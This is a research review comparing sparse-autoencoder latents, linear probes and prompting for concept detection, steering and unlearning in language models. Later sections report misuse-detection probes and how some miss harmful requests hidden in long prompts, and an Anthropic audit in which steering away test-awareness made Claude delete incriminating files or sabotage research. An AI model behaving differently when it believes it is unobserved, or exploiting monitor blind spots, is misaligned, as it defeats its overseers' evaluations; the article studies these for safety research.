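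For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by replying to ordinary instructions while working the concept into the text. The negative examples are replies that the Gemma model under study gave to other instructions, with no concept added. The 144 training examples contain only these two kinds. The test set has about 72 examples per concept and adds hard negatives, also written by GPT-4o-mini, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be a reply about a bank that lends money.

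| Method | What it uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Activations and 144 labelled examples | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Activations and 144 labelled examples | 0.940 |
| Prompting | The text and a description of the concept | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | Activations, an SAE and 144 labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Bag-of-words | The text and 144 labelled examples | 0.914 |
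| SAE latent chosen by its description | Activations and an SAE | 0.695 |

The difference between the two leading methods is not statistically significant. Prompting, which came first on AxBench's steering test, was slightly behind the best activation-based methods on detection. The language model rated each text only from 0 to 2, so many texts probably tied, and its score may understate how well it can detect concepts.

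Both SAE rows use a single latent from the same dictionary, so the gap between 0.695 and 0.917 comes from how the researchers picked it. The latent whose description matched a concept was often not the best one for detecting it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Using labelled examples to pick the latent largely solves this problem, but anyone who has them can also compute a difference-in-means, which scored higher than the chosen latent at all four layers.

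A bag-of-words classifier, which never sees the network, ranks a positive example above a negative one 91.4% of the time. The figure for the latent chosen using the labels is 91.7%, which is little evidence that the latent represents anything beyond vocabulary. Difference-in-means improves on bag-of-words, reducing the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8.6% to 5.8%.

Word counts do so well partly because a text written to include a concept usually contains words for it. They may also benefit from how the training data was made. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote all the negatives, so a classifier can do well by recognising words that GPT-4o-mini tends to use. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bag-of-words exploits statistical biases in generated text. A probe can exploit them too. The hard negatives provide some protection, since a classifier that had only learned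 to recognise GPT-4o-mini's writing would wrongly flag them.

The methods differ more when the share of positive examples is more realistic. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to the balanced data, leaving about 1% of examples positive. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, difference-in-means fell from an F1 of 0.918 to 0.711, and the latent chosen by its description fell from 0.765 to 0.281. Bag-of-words fell from 0.881 to 0.529, which widened its gap with difference-in-means from 0.037 to 0.182.

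Word counts detect some concepts better than others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts on toxic text and jailbreaks, which tend to have a distinctive vocabulary. On sentiment, word counts reached 0.83 and a method based on activations reached 0.97, because counting words separately misses the meaning of phrases like "not bad". Word counts also need more labels. On toxicity, they scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

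The margin can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained detectors of sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. Detectors using word counts from the replies had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe's for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.03 to 0.08 below for Llama-3.1-8B. On one of the two Gemma datasets, the word-count detector reached an AUROC of 0.97.

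*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this into a rule. Its measure of what activations add is:

h_adds = accuracy of the best probe − accuracy of the strongest baseline

One baseline always guesses the most common answer, and the other is a classifier trained on the text of the question. A probe's result counts as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe outperforms these baselines.

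The text baseline also needs access to all the text the probe could have drawn on. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that reason about whether to intervene in a situation. Before the reasoning, probes predicted the decision only modestly better than word counts on the prompt, but after it they did much better. This shows that the decision was not simply predictable from the prompt. But by then the model had written out its reasoning, which the word counts did not cover. A text classifier trained on the reasoning would show whether the activations contained anything more.

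### Cases where SAE probes won

The results in favour of SAE probes mostly come from settings unlike those above. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to recognise dangerous requests about biology (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They trained the SAEs on extra biology text and used each latent's highest value in the prompt as a classifier input. SAE probes matched or slightly outperformed probes on raw activations on the synthetic test sets. On a test set translated into several languages and other encodings, they reached 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

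On prompts from people, however, raw activations did better. The team presented the work as preliminary. They also found that a classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct did about as well as one trained on the latents. A good score therefore does not show that the dictionary has isolated the relevant concepts. The researchers suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks the latents, which leaves traces of every concept in the unreconstructed part.

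The success with translated prompts also seems to conflict with the failure of the "living room" latent in French. But the Anthropic classifiers could combine many latents, from SAEs trained on extra text about the relevant subject, whereas the "living room" result came from a single latent in a general-purpose SAE. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found a similar pattern at OpenAI with an SAE of about half a million latents trained on GPT-4o. A probe on each latent's highest value across the tokens detected harassment, violence and false answers better than a probe on the last token. But in two of four tests, the SAE probe did worse on unfamiliar data than a last-token probe with the same score on familiar data. On film reviews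 with few training examples, it did worse even on familiar data, apparently because the model gathers sentiment at the end of the text and the other tokens add noise. The last-token probe is also a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe that weighted all the tokens removed much of the SAEs' lead.

The best case for SAE probes comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the SAE probes that the Japanese company put into use to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the probes had to be trained on synthetic data, but they had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. SAE probes lost less accuracy than probes on raw activations when moved from synthetic to real messages. They also beat attention probes, which learn how much weight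 to give each token, even after the team had tried many settings and several variants of the attention probes.

Goodfire is reporting on its own product, but the baselines were serious. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier results. The detector had to classify single tokens rather than whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying model, Llama 3.1 8B, handles less well. The SAE was also small, with eight latents per dimension, which may have stopped it from splitting concepts into narrow variants. In a separate comparison on English text alone, SAE probes did not beat activation probes.

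Yet a much smaller text model, fine-tuned on the same task, found as many exact matches as the SAE probe, and more matches when partial ones counted. That result also helps in interpreting Llama 3.1 8B's improvement from an F1 of 51% when prompted to do the task to 96% when Goodfire put an SAE probe on its activations. Some of the improvement may come from learning what counts as a match, because the probe had labelled examples and the prompted model did not. It could also mean that the activations contain information the model can't express. Goodfire argues for probes because adding one to a model that is already running takes almost no extra compute, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new task.

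SAE probes have also had some success with images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), SAE features gave better out-of-distribution accuracy than the original activations in most of the vision models tested, with one exception. The researchers suspect that training the SAEs on the same image collection as the classifier made the classes easier to separate.

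The negative studies, mainly the one with 113 datasets, may also have handicapped SAEs by using one layer for every task. A model might represent a concept with a few directions at layer 12 and spread it over many by layer 20. A probe limited to 16 latents would then perform badly at layer 20, while a linear probe could combine many weakly related directions. A fairer test would use validation scores to choose among several layers for every method. AxBench gives some reason to doubt that this would reverse the result, since the label-chosen latent trailed at every layer Wu and colleagues tried, but they did not pick the best layer for each concept. The objection applies less to the DeepMind study, which had only one concept and used a layer chosen with that concept in mind.

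### Probes against a language model that reads the text

Linear probes should also be compared with a second language model that reads the same text and judges it, though the second model needs far more computation. A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B needs 2,304 multiplications per token, while even a language model with two billion weights needs around two billion, nearly a million times as many. The probe saves this computation only if the monitored model has already processed the text and someone has kept the activations. Otherwise, as *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes, a probe also requires a full pass through the model.

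In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language models at detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B using synthetic conversations, and used a word-count classifier to remove examples with giveaway words such as "trivial". On six other datasets, the probes did about as well as prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion weights, but worse than prompted models with 27 and 70 billion. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

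GPT-4o labelled the test conversations. The researchers checked samples by hand, but labels from one language model may still favour other language models that read the text in a similar way. The probes improved with as few as 32 labelled examples from the data they would be used on. With more examples, they overtook the prompted 70-billion-weight model, which did not have these extra labels.

Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports how well various detectors recognised requests for help with cyberattacks. The table's overall error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

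| Detector | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 10.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 3.33% |
| Windowed attention probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 10.64% |
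| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 70.48% |

The plain linear probe missed nearly every attack that placed a short harmful request beside hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. It averages its score over all tokens, so the request barely changes the result. The near-perfect linear probe in the earlier DeepMind study had been tested only on much shorter prompts. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, so the surrounding code doesn't dilute the request's score.

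The better probes came close to the prompted Flash model at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost, but they had also received more tuning. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times and kept the run with the best validation score. For the language models, they tried eight alternative prompts, and none helped much. The lowest error came from a combined system in which a probe passed its least certain cases, roughly 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

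In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes beat larger commercial language models at recognising harmful requests. But the researchers had not fine-tuned those models on the dataset or worked much on the prompt. The probes had learned the dataset's boundary between harmful and harmless requests from labels, while the prompted models had to guess it.

Low running costs are a good reason to use a probe, but they don't show that activations contain information missing from the text. To test for that, researchers can give one detector both the text and the activations and see whether it outperforms a good detector that uses only the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes such a test for AI agents. In one of its settings, the text-based detector combines word counts, details of the task and tools, and three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model given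 the same history. The researchers then measure how much adding activations improves the detector's predictions.

Results disagree on whether combining a probe with a language model improves detection. McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging the two scores helped even when the language model was the weaker detector, so the two were making different mistakes. Tillman and Mossing trained a classifier on a probe's score and GPT-4o's yes-or-no answer, and it did no better than the stronger of the two alone. Their probe read the activations after GPT-4o had seen a question about the text, so its score and GPT-4o's answer probably shared more information. This kind of probe needed the fewest labelled examples and generally performed well on unfamiliar data, but it loses much of the computational savings because the model has to process the text again along with the question.

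Activations seem most likely to add something when the answer is not in the text. Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o obscure factual questions and tried to detect its false answers. With enough training data, every type of probe did substantially better than asking GPT-4o whether its answer was correct. Putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt did not help on the tasks where they tried it. They did not fine-tune a language model on the thousands of labels used to train the probes, though they report that a much smaller fine-tuned model matched or slightly beat their best methods at moderation. Without that comparison on false answers, it is unclear how much of the probes' lead came from the activations and how much from the labels.

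## Steering behaviour: prompting and fine-tuning against changes to activations

A direction that can be used to detect a concept may have no influence on the model's output. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's activations along that direction and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. The simplest baseline is an instruction in the prompt, which also changes the activations but requires no theory about them.

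### Strength and damage

The basic operation adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at one layer, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αw

Here h is the activation vector, w is the direction and α is the strength. The direction can come from difference-in-means, a linear probe or an SAE's dictionary. Some researchers instead hold an SAE latent at a fixed value α. If the latent would otherwise have the value z, and the rest of the activation vector is unchanged, the result is h + (α − z)d, where d is the latent's direction. This still adds a multiple of a direction to h, but the strength, α − z, depends on how active the latent already was.

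The hard part is choosing the strength α. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of using a latent for hair to steer a Gemma 2 model as it continues the words "She saw a". At low strength, the latent had no visible effect. At a well-chosen strength, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated the word "hair" over and over.

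Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off across the methods they tested on AxBench. Stronger steering always made the replies less relevant to the user's request. It also made the target concept more prominent, but in earlier layers the concept faded again once the steering passed a certain strength. A fair comparison of steering methods therefore has to measure how much relevance is lost as well as how prominent the concept becomes.

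### How AxBench scores a steered reply

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten ordinary instructions from a public collection and generate replies of up to 128 tokens at 14 different strengths. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. C is for how well the reply includes the concept, I for how well it relates to the instruction, and F for fluency. The reply's score is their harmonic mean:

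S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so nonsensical text scores 0 however often it mentions the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen published steered replies that illustrate these scores. With an alcohol latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and warned the user about excessive drinking. The judge gave this reply 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. With a China latent turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing a tour of Beijing. That reply received 2 for the concept but 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0.

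Five of the ten instructions are for choosing the best strength for each concept and method, and only the other five count towards the result. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength setting.

The judge makes mistakes. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a latent matched to physical training made the model fill a drawing with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. Their small trial with Danish students produced no clear evidence that the judge favours some steering methods over others.

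### Prompting came first and the probe nearly last

The table gives average scores over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by learning a small transformation of the activations on the prompt's tokens, without changing the weights. The last column gives the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE latent chosen by its description, with ties counting as half.

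| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0–2) | Win rate against the SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text before the instruction | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a learned transformation | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | Every weight | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Some weight matrices | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 | 81.8% |
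| Difference-in-means | Activations, along one computed direction | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | Activations, along one dictionary direction | 0.165 | – |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | Activations, along one dictionary direction | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | Activations, along the classifier's direction | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Prompting had a clear lead only on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting and LoReFT both averaged about 0.71, and full fine-tuning was close behind. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to 1.07, while LoReFT reached only 0.77. More capable models are probably better at following an instruction to bring in a topic, so prompting should become a harder baseline to beat as models improve.

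The table has no row for an unsteered model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports this baseline for 50 AxBench concepts, with scores of 0.164 for a Llama model, 0.159 for a Qwen model and 0.169 for a Gemma model. The scores are presumably above zero because some concepts appear in ordinary replies. The concepts and models differ from those in the table, so the comparison is rough, but the average SAE latent seems to have done about as well as no steering, and the linear probe may have made the replies worse.

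The probe's failure at steering is surprising because it was one of the best detectors. Difference-in-means detected concepts about equally well from the same labels, yet its steering score was more than twice as high. One likely reason is that a classifier can benefit from activations unrelated to the concept. Suppose one activation equals the concept plus background noise, and another equals the noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering along that direction raises the first activation but also lowers the second, which is unrelated to the concept. The averages of positive and negative examples differ only in the first activation, so difference-in-means gives (1, 0), which changes only the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar point about SAEs, which is why they steer with the decoder's directions and not the encoder's.

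Choosing latents with labels supports the same conclusion, since it made the SAE a much better detector but slightly lowered its steering score. The baseline therefore has to suit the task. A linear probe is a demanding baseline for claims about detection but a very weak one for claims about steering, where a latent that beats it may still steer far less well than a prompt.

### Training one direction to detect and steer

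ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, tries to get both abilities from a single direction w. For each token i of a training text, it computes a detection score:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ·w)

It then averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to the activations of every token. With these altered activations, the model has to predict the words of a reply that contains the concept. Training adjusts w to minimise

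L = −Σ log P(next word) + λ Σ aᵢ

where the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k. The first term rewards a direction that makes the model write about the concept. The second keeps the detection score low on most tokens. Because the strength of the push depends on the detection scores, w has to pick up the concept in the text as well as produce it.

ReFT-r1 scored 0.938 at detection, not significantly different from the best methods, and was the only single-direction method to come near fine-tuning at steering. Wu and colleagues suggest that progress may depend on learning detection and steering together.

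A later result casts doubt on that explanation. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained an ordinary steering vector to make the desired replies more likely, without the mechanism that ties the vector's strength to detection. At layer 20, it scored 0.504 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.633 on Gemma-2-9B, against 0.509 and 0.630 for ReFT-r1. Most of ReFT-r1's advantage over difference-in-means therefore seems to come from training the vector on the model's output. The detection mechanism allows the same direction to be used for detection as well, but adds little to steering.

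### Better ways to choose latents

Supporters of SAEs reasonably objected that AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs performed poorly at least partly because these descriptions are shallow. The descriptions are also based on the texts that activate a latent, not on how the latent affects the output.

Arad and colleagues separate these two roles. They multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word predictions, and list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. They calculate its output score by amplifying the latent while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measuring how much more likely the listed tokens become. This needs only one pass through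 the model and no labelled examples.

The two scores are seldom high for the same latent. High input scores occur mostly in early layers and high output scores mostly in late ones. A layer 8 latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it enough made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

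On AxBench, keeping only SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 gave average steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that brings SAEs close to supervised methods.

Part of that improvement doesn't come from choosing latents. In their own rerun without the filter, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each rating over five replies before taking the harmonic mean, which can't lower the score. Suppose one fluent reply includes the concept but ignores the question, and another fluent reply answers the question but leaves out the concept. AxBench gives both 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1 for the concept, 1 for answering the question and 2 for fluency, and a score of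 1.2.

When the filter removes a latent, the SAE's average also loses the concept that latent was meant to produce, while the averages for prompting and LoRA still include it. In a sample of latents from all layers, even the much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The result is good evidence that the output score finds latents that can steer, but weaker evidence that SAEs compete with other methods, because the filter may have removed the latent for the concept a user wants.

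Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the descriptions with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For every latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's words on which the latent was active predicted the tag. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each matched latent and had the judge look for the tag.

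On several forums, the SAE latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. A control with 100 random latents and their original descriptions mostly reproduced the earlier poor scores, so the new matches made a difference. The output score contributed little. On the concept rating alone, SAE steering nearly matched prompting, which is good evidence that these latents cause what their labels describe. The remaining gap in the overall score must then come mainly from less relevant or less fluent replies. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research.

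SAEs that match LoRA still steer much less well than prompting does. On Gemma-2-9B, LoRA scored about 0.6 in AxBench and prompting about 1.07, and Jørgensen and Hansen say that their SAEs are not fully competitive with prompting. When they reran prompting with the new labels, its score rose too, probably because a label like "baseball" is easier to follow than many of the original descriptions. They didn't rerun LoRA, which might also have improved. They failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

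Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the strength separately for each latent, because they expected latents to need different values. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength for each concept and scaled it by the latent's highest known activation. The actual difference may be that Jørgensen and Hansen based the choice on 15 replies at a time, not five.

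The LoRA baseline was also weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a LoRA that was trained at four learning rates and used, for each concept, the rate that worked best on the other 499 concepts. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 for LoRA in AxBench and at most 0.73 for prompting. No one has reported an equally well-tuned LoRA on the larger model, but a claim that SAEs match fine-tuning now has to be tested against a LoRA tuned this well.

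More recent work treats the choice of latent and strength as an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly researchers must push each latent, using only information from the SAE's dictionary, such as how close the latent's direction lies to others. The predictions worked moderately well, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value, but were weaker in deep layers. An SAE needs no further training for each new concept, but users still have to search for a latent and a strength that work, and the comparison should include this effort.

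### Other steering methods have caught up with prompting

Methods that don't use SAEs have improved much more. The scores in the table are for layer 20, except where a method changes every layer. All the trained methods were trained on examples of the concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
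| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Vectors trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePS, which trains a steering vector on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the reply with the concept when the vector is added to the activations, and the other reply when the vector's direction is removed from them. RePS still produces a single direction, but on the larger model it scored almost three times as high as difference-in-means.

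*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to read a description of a concept and produce a steering vector for it. It slightly outperformed prompting on concepts from its training data but did worse on new ones. On the new concepts, it scored 0.608 and 0.934 on the two models, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte asked what a prompt does to the activations. They ran the model on the same reply with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences were large on some tokens and almost zero on others, whereas a standard steering vector pushes every token equally hard. They therefore trained a direction z for each layer, with a strength that depends on the activations at each token:

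h′ = h + α · ReLU(h·u + b) · z

Here u and b are learned, and training makes the altered activations resemble those produced by the prompt. This method beat prompting on both models, though on the smaller model the replies contained more of the concept but were noticeably less relevant. Constant vectors, trained in the same way and added at every layer, reached 1.053 on the larger model, close to prompting's 1.075. Adding fixed directions can therefore work, and difference-in-means did badly in AxBench largely because of how it finds its direction and where it applies it.

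FLAS, from *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), moves the activations in three small steps and recomputes the direction after each one. Like a prompt, it needs only a description of the concept. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.113 against 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B. The paper gives a 95% interval of about ±0.05 for the FLAS score on the smaller model. If the uncertainty on the larger model is similar, the scores there don't show which method is better. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting.

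These wins are over prompts that nobody tuned. GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt for each concept, while the trained methods learned from many examples and their developers chose among several designs. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the training replies and judged the results, so the trained methods may have gained from learning a style that it rates highly. The prompting score itself seems reliable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a rerun on Gemma-2-9B that scored 1.079, with prompts averaging 93 tokens.

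Results on other tasks are mixed. Heyman and Vandeputte tested steering towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, setting the strength so that each method's replies were as coherent as those from prompting. Their best method scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 for trait expression on three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Prompting was better at following instructions about the format of a reply on two of four models. With Gemma-2-9B, prompting produced the right format 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best activation method. Combining a prompt with one of their single-layer methods raised Gemma's rate to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, although it made some other models less coherent.

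The new methods also explain less about how the model works than an SAE latent is meant to. FLAS adds a trained module of 255 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B, and its success doesn't identify a component that the model already used for the concept. Steering through activations can now match or beat a simple prompt on AxBench, but steering with SAE latents has not done so.

### When a prompt is no substitute

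Other text that the model reads can counteract a prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained interventions to keep a concept out of a model's replies, and these withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated an equivalent instruction. Someone who controls the model but not everything it reads may therefore prefer to change the activations, even if a prompt works better on ordinary requests.

Activation steering is also useful for questions about a model's internal state. The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the model's suspicion that it was being tested made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Telling the model in the prompt that the situation is real is a poor remedy, because a suspicious model could take this as another sign of a test.

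Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions, but it said in over 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". For each of the other four, they took a pair of short prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation, and subtracted the activations for the second from those for the first. They steered against each direction at every token.

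All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, but most interventions had misalignment rates of 1–5% or zero. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files, while the model with the direction for testing suppressed did its routine work and then deleted them.

Any strong disturbance to the model could also cause such a change. Anthropic therefore repeated the experiment with ten random SAE latents, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. The random latents reduced talk of testing less than the chosen ones did, and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the chosen SAE directions did something specific, but it is less conclusive for the directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers scaled those separately. According to Nanda and colleagues, the most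 effective direction came from prompt pairs, and a random push of exactly its size might have been more disruptive.

The effect also depended on the test. Steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases) in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, so Sonnet 4.5 remained better behaved even when steering suppressed its awareness of testing. Anthropic concludes that this awareness explains only part of the improvement.

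It is less certain what the steering removed. The directions might mix suspicion of a test with ethical caution, although the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour. In the file-deletion example, the steered model acted without reasoning aloud. This is unusual when it misbehaves without steering, so the intervention may have impaired its reasoning. The 8% therefore measures what the model can do under this intervention, not how often it would misbehave in real use.

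The problem has continued in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use. So far, the company has found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

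## Removing knowledge, bias or unwanted output

Anthropic's researchers tried to remove test awareness from a model by steering against it, whereas AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept. Removal looks more promising for mechanistic methods. An instruction not to reveal something leaves the knowledge in place, and other text may override it. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other things. But if researchers know which latent carries a concept, they can hold it at zero, which subtracts its contribution from the activations. This changes nothing when the latent is already inactive, so the side effects should be small.

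This argument assumes that the place where researchers find a concept is a good place to remove it. Hase and colleagues tested a similar assumption about facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). An existing method for locating a fact adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores the original activations at one layer, and measures how far the right answer recovers. A large recovery suggested that the layer stored the fact. Researchers had supported such findings by showing that editing the suggested layer changed the model's answer. Hase and colleagues found that the size of the recovery barely predicted where editing worked best. A successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the layer was necessary or the best choice, because edits elsewhere might work just as well.

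### Hazardous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget hazardous biology. They used WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Because a model can guess the answer to a four-option question, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 for the older model. They measured side effects with questions on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, and with the increase in prediction loss on ordinary web text.

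The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method. It trains the model to produce activations pointing in a random direction on hazardous texts and nearly the same activations as before on ordinary texts.

Setting a latent to zero did not work. In one detailed example, the model still assigned more than 99% probability to the correct answer after the researchers zeroed a relevant latent. They had to hold the latent at a negative value whenever it became active. At about −20, the model assigned more than 99% probability to a wrong answer, and its answers to unrelated questions did not get worse. But the latent's highest recorded value was only about 11, so the intervention did much more than cancel the latent's contribution, and pushed the activations hard in the opposite direction. A model that had lost the knowledge would presumably have been unsure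 rather than confident in a wrong answer.

To remove more knowledge, Farrell and colleagues chose SAE latents that were often active on hazardous texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and suppressed 10, 20 or 50 of them at once. On Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the hazardous score about as much as RMU did, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more. The SAE method did less damage than RMU on web text. RMU also had side effects on the older model, which chose option A on 62% of questions afterward, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve a great deal.

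They also tested whether the latents' directions mattered, by keeping the chosen latents as triggers but pushing the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to web text, so the effect depended on the original directions. On the older model, the random directions worked as well as the chosen ones. It seems that any large disturbance spoiled the answer there, and that the latents were needed only to detect the topic, which a linear probe could have done.

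### Later comparisons with fine-tuning

The best results for SAEs since then come from combining them with fine-tuning. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) identifies latents that are more active on hazardous texts than on related harmless ones, then trains a LoRA to make them less active on the hazardous texts while keeping the model's activations on harmless texts close to the original. The change is in the weights, so downloaded copies of the model include it, whereas anyone who runs the model can leave out an intervention on its activations.

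They compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, another fine-tuning method, and tried 200 settings for each method. The table gives their results for hazardous biology on Llama-3.1-8B. Random guessing would get about 25% of the hazardous questions right.

| Method | Hazardous questions | Harmless biology | General knowledge | Fluency on the topic (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
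| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

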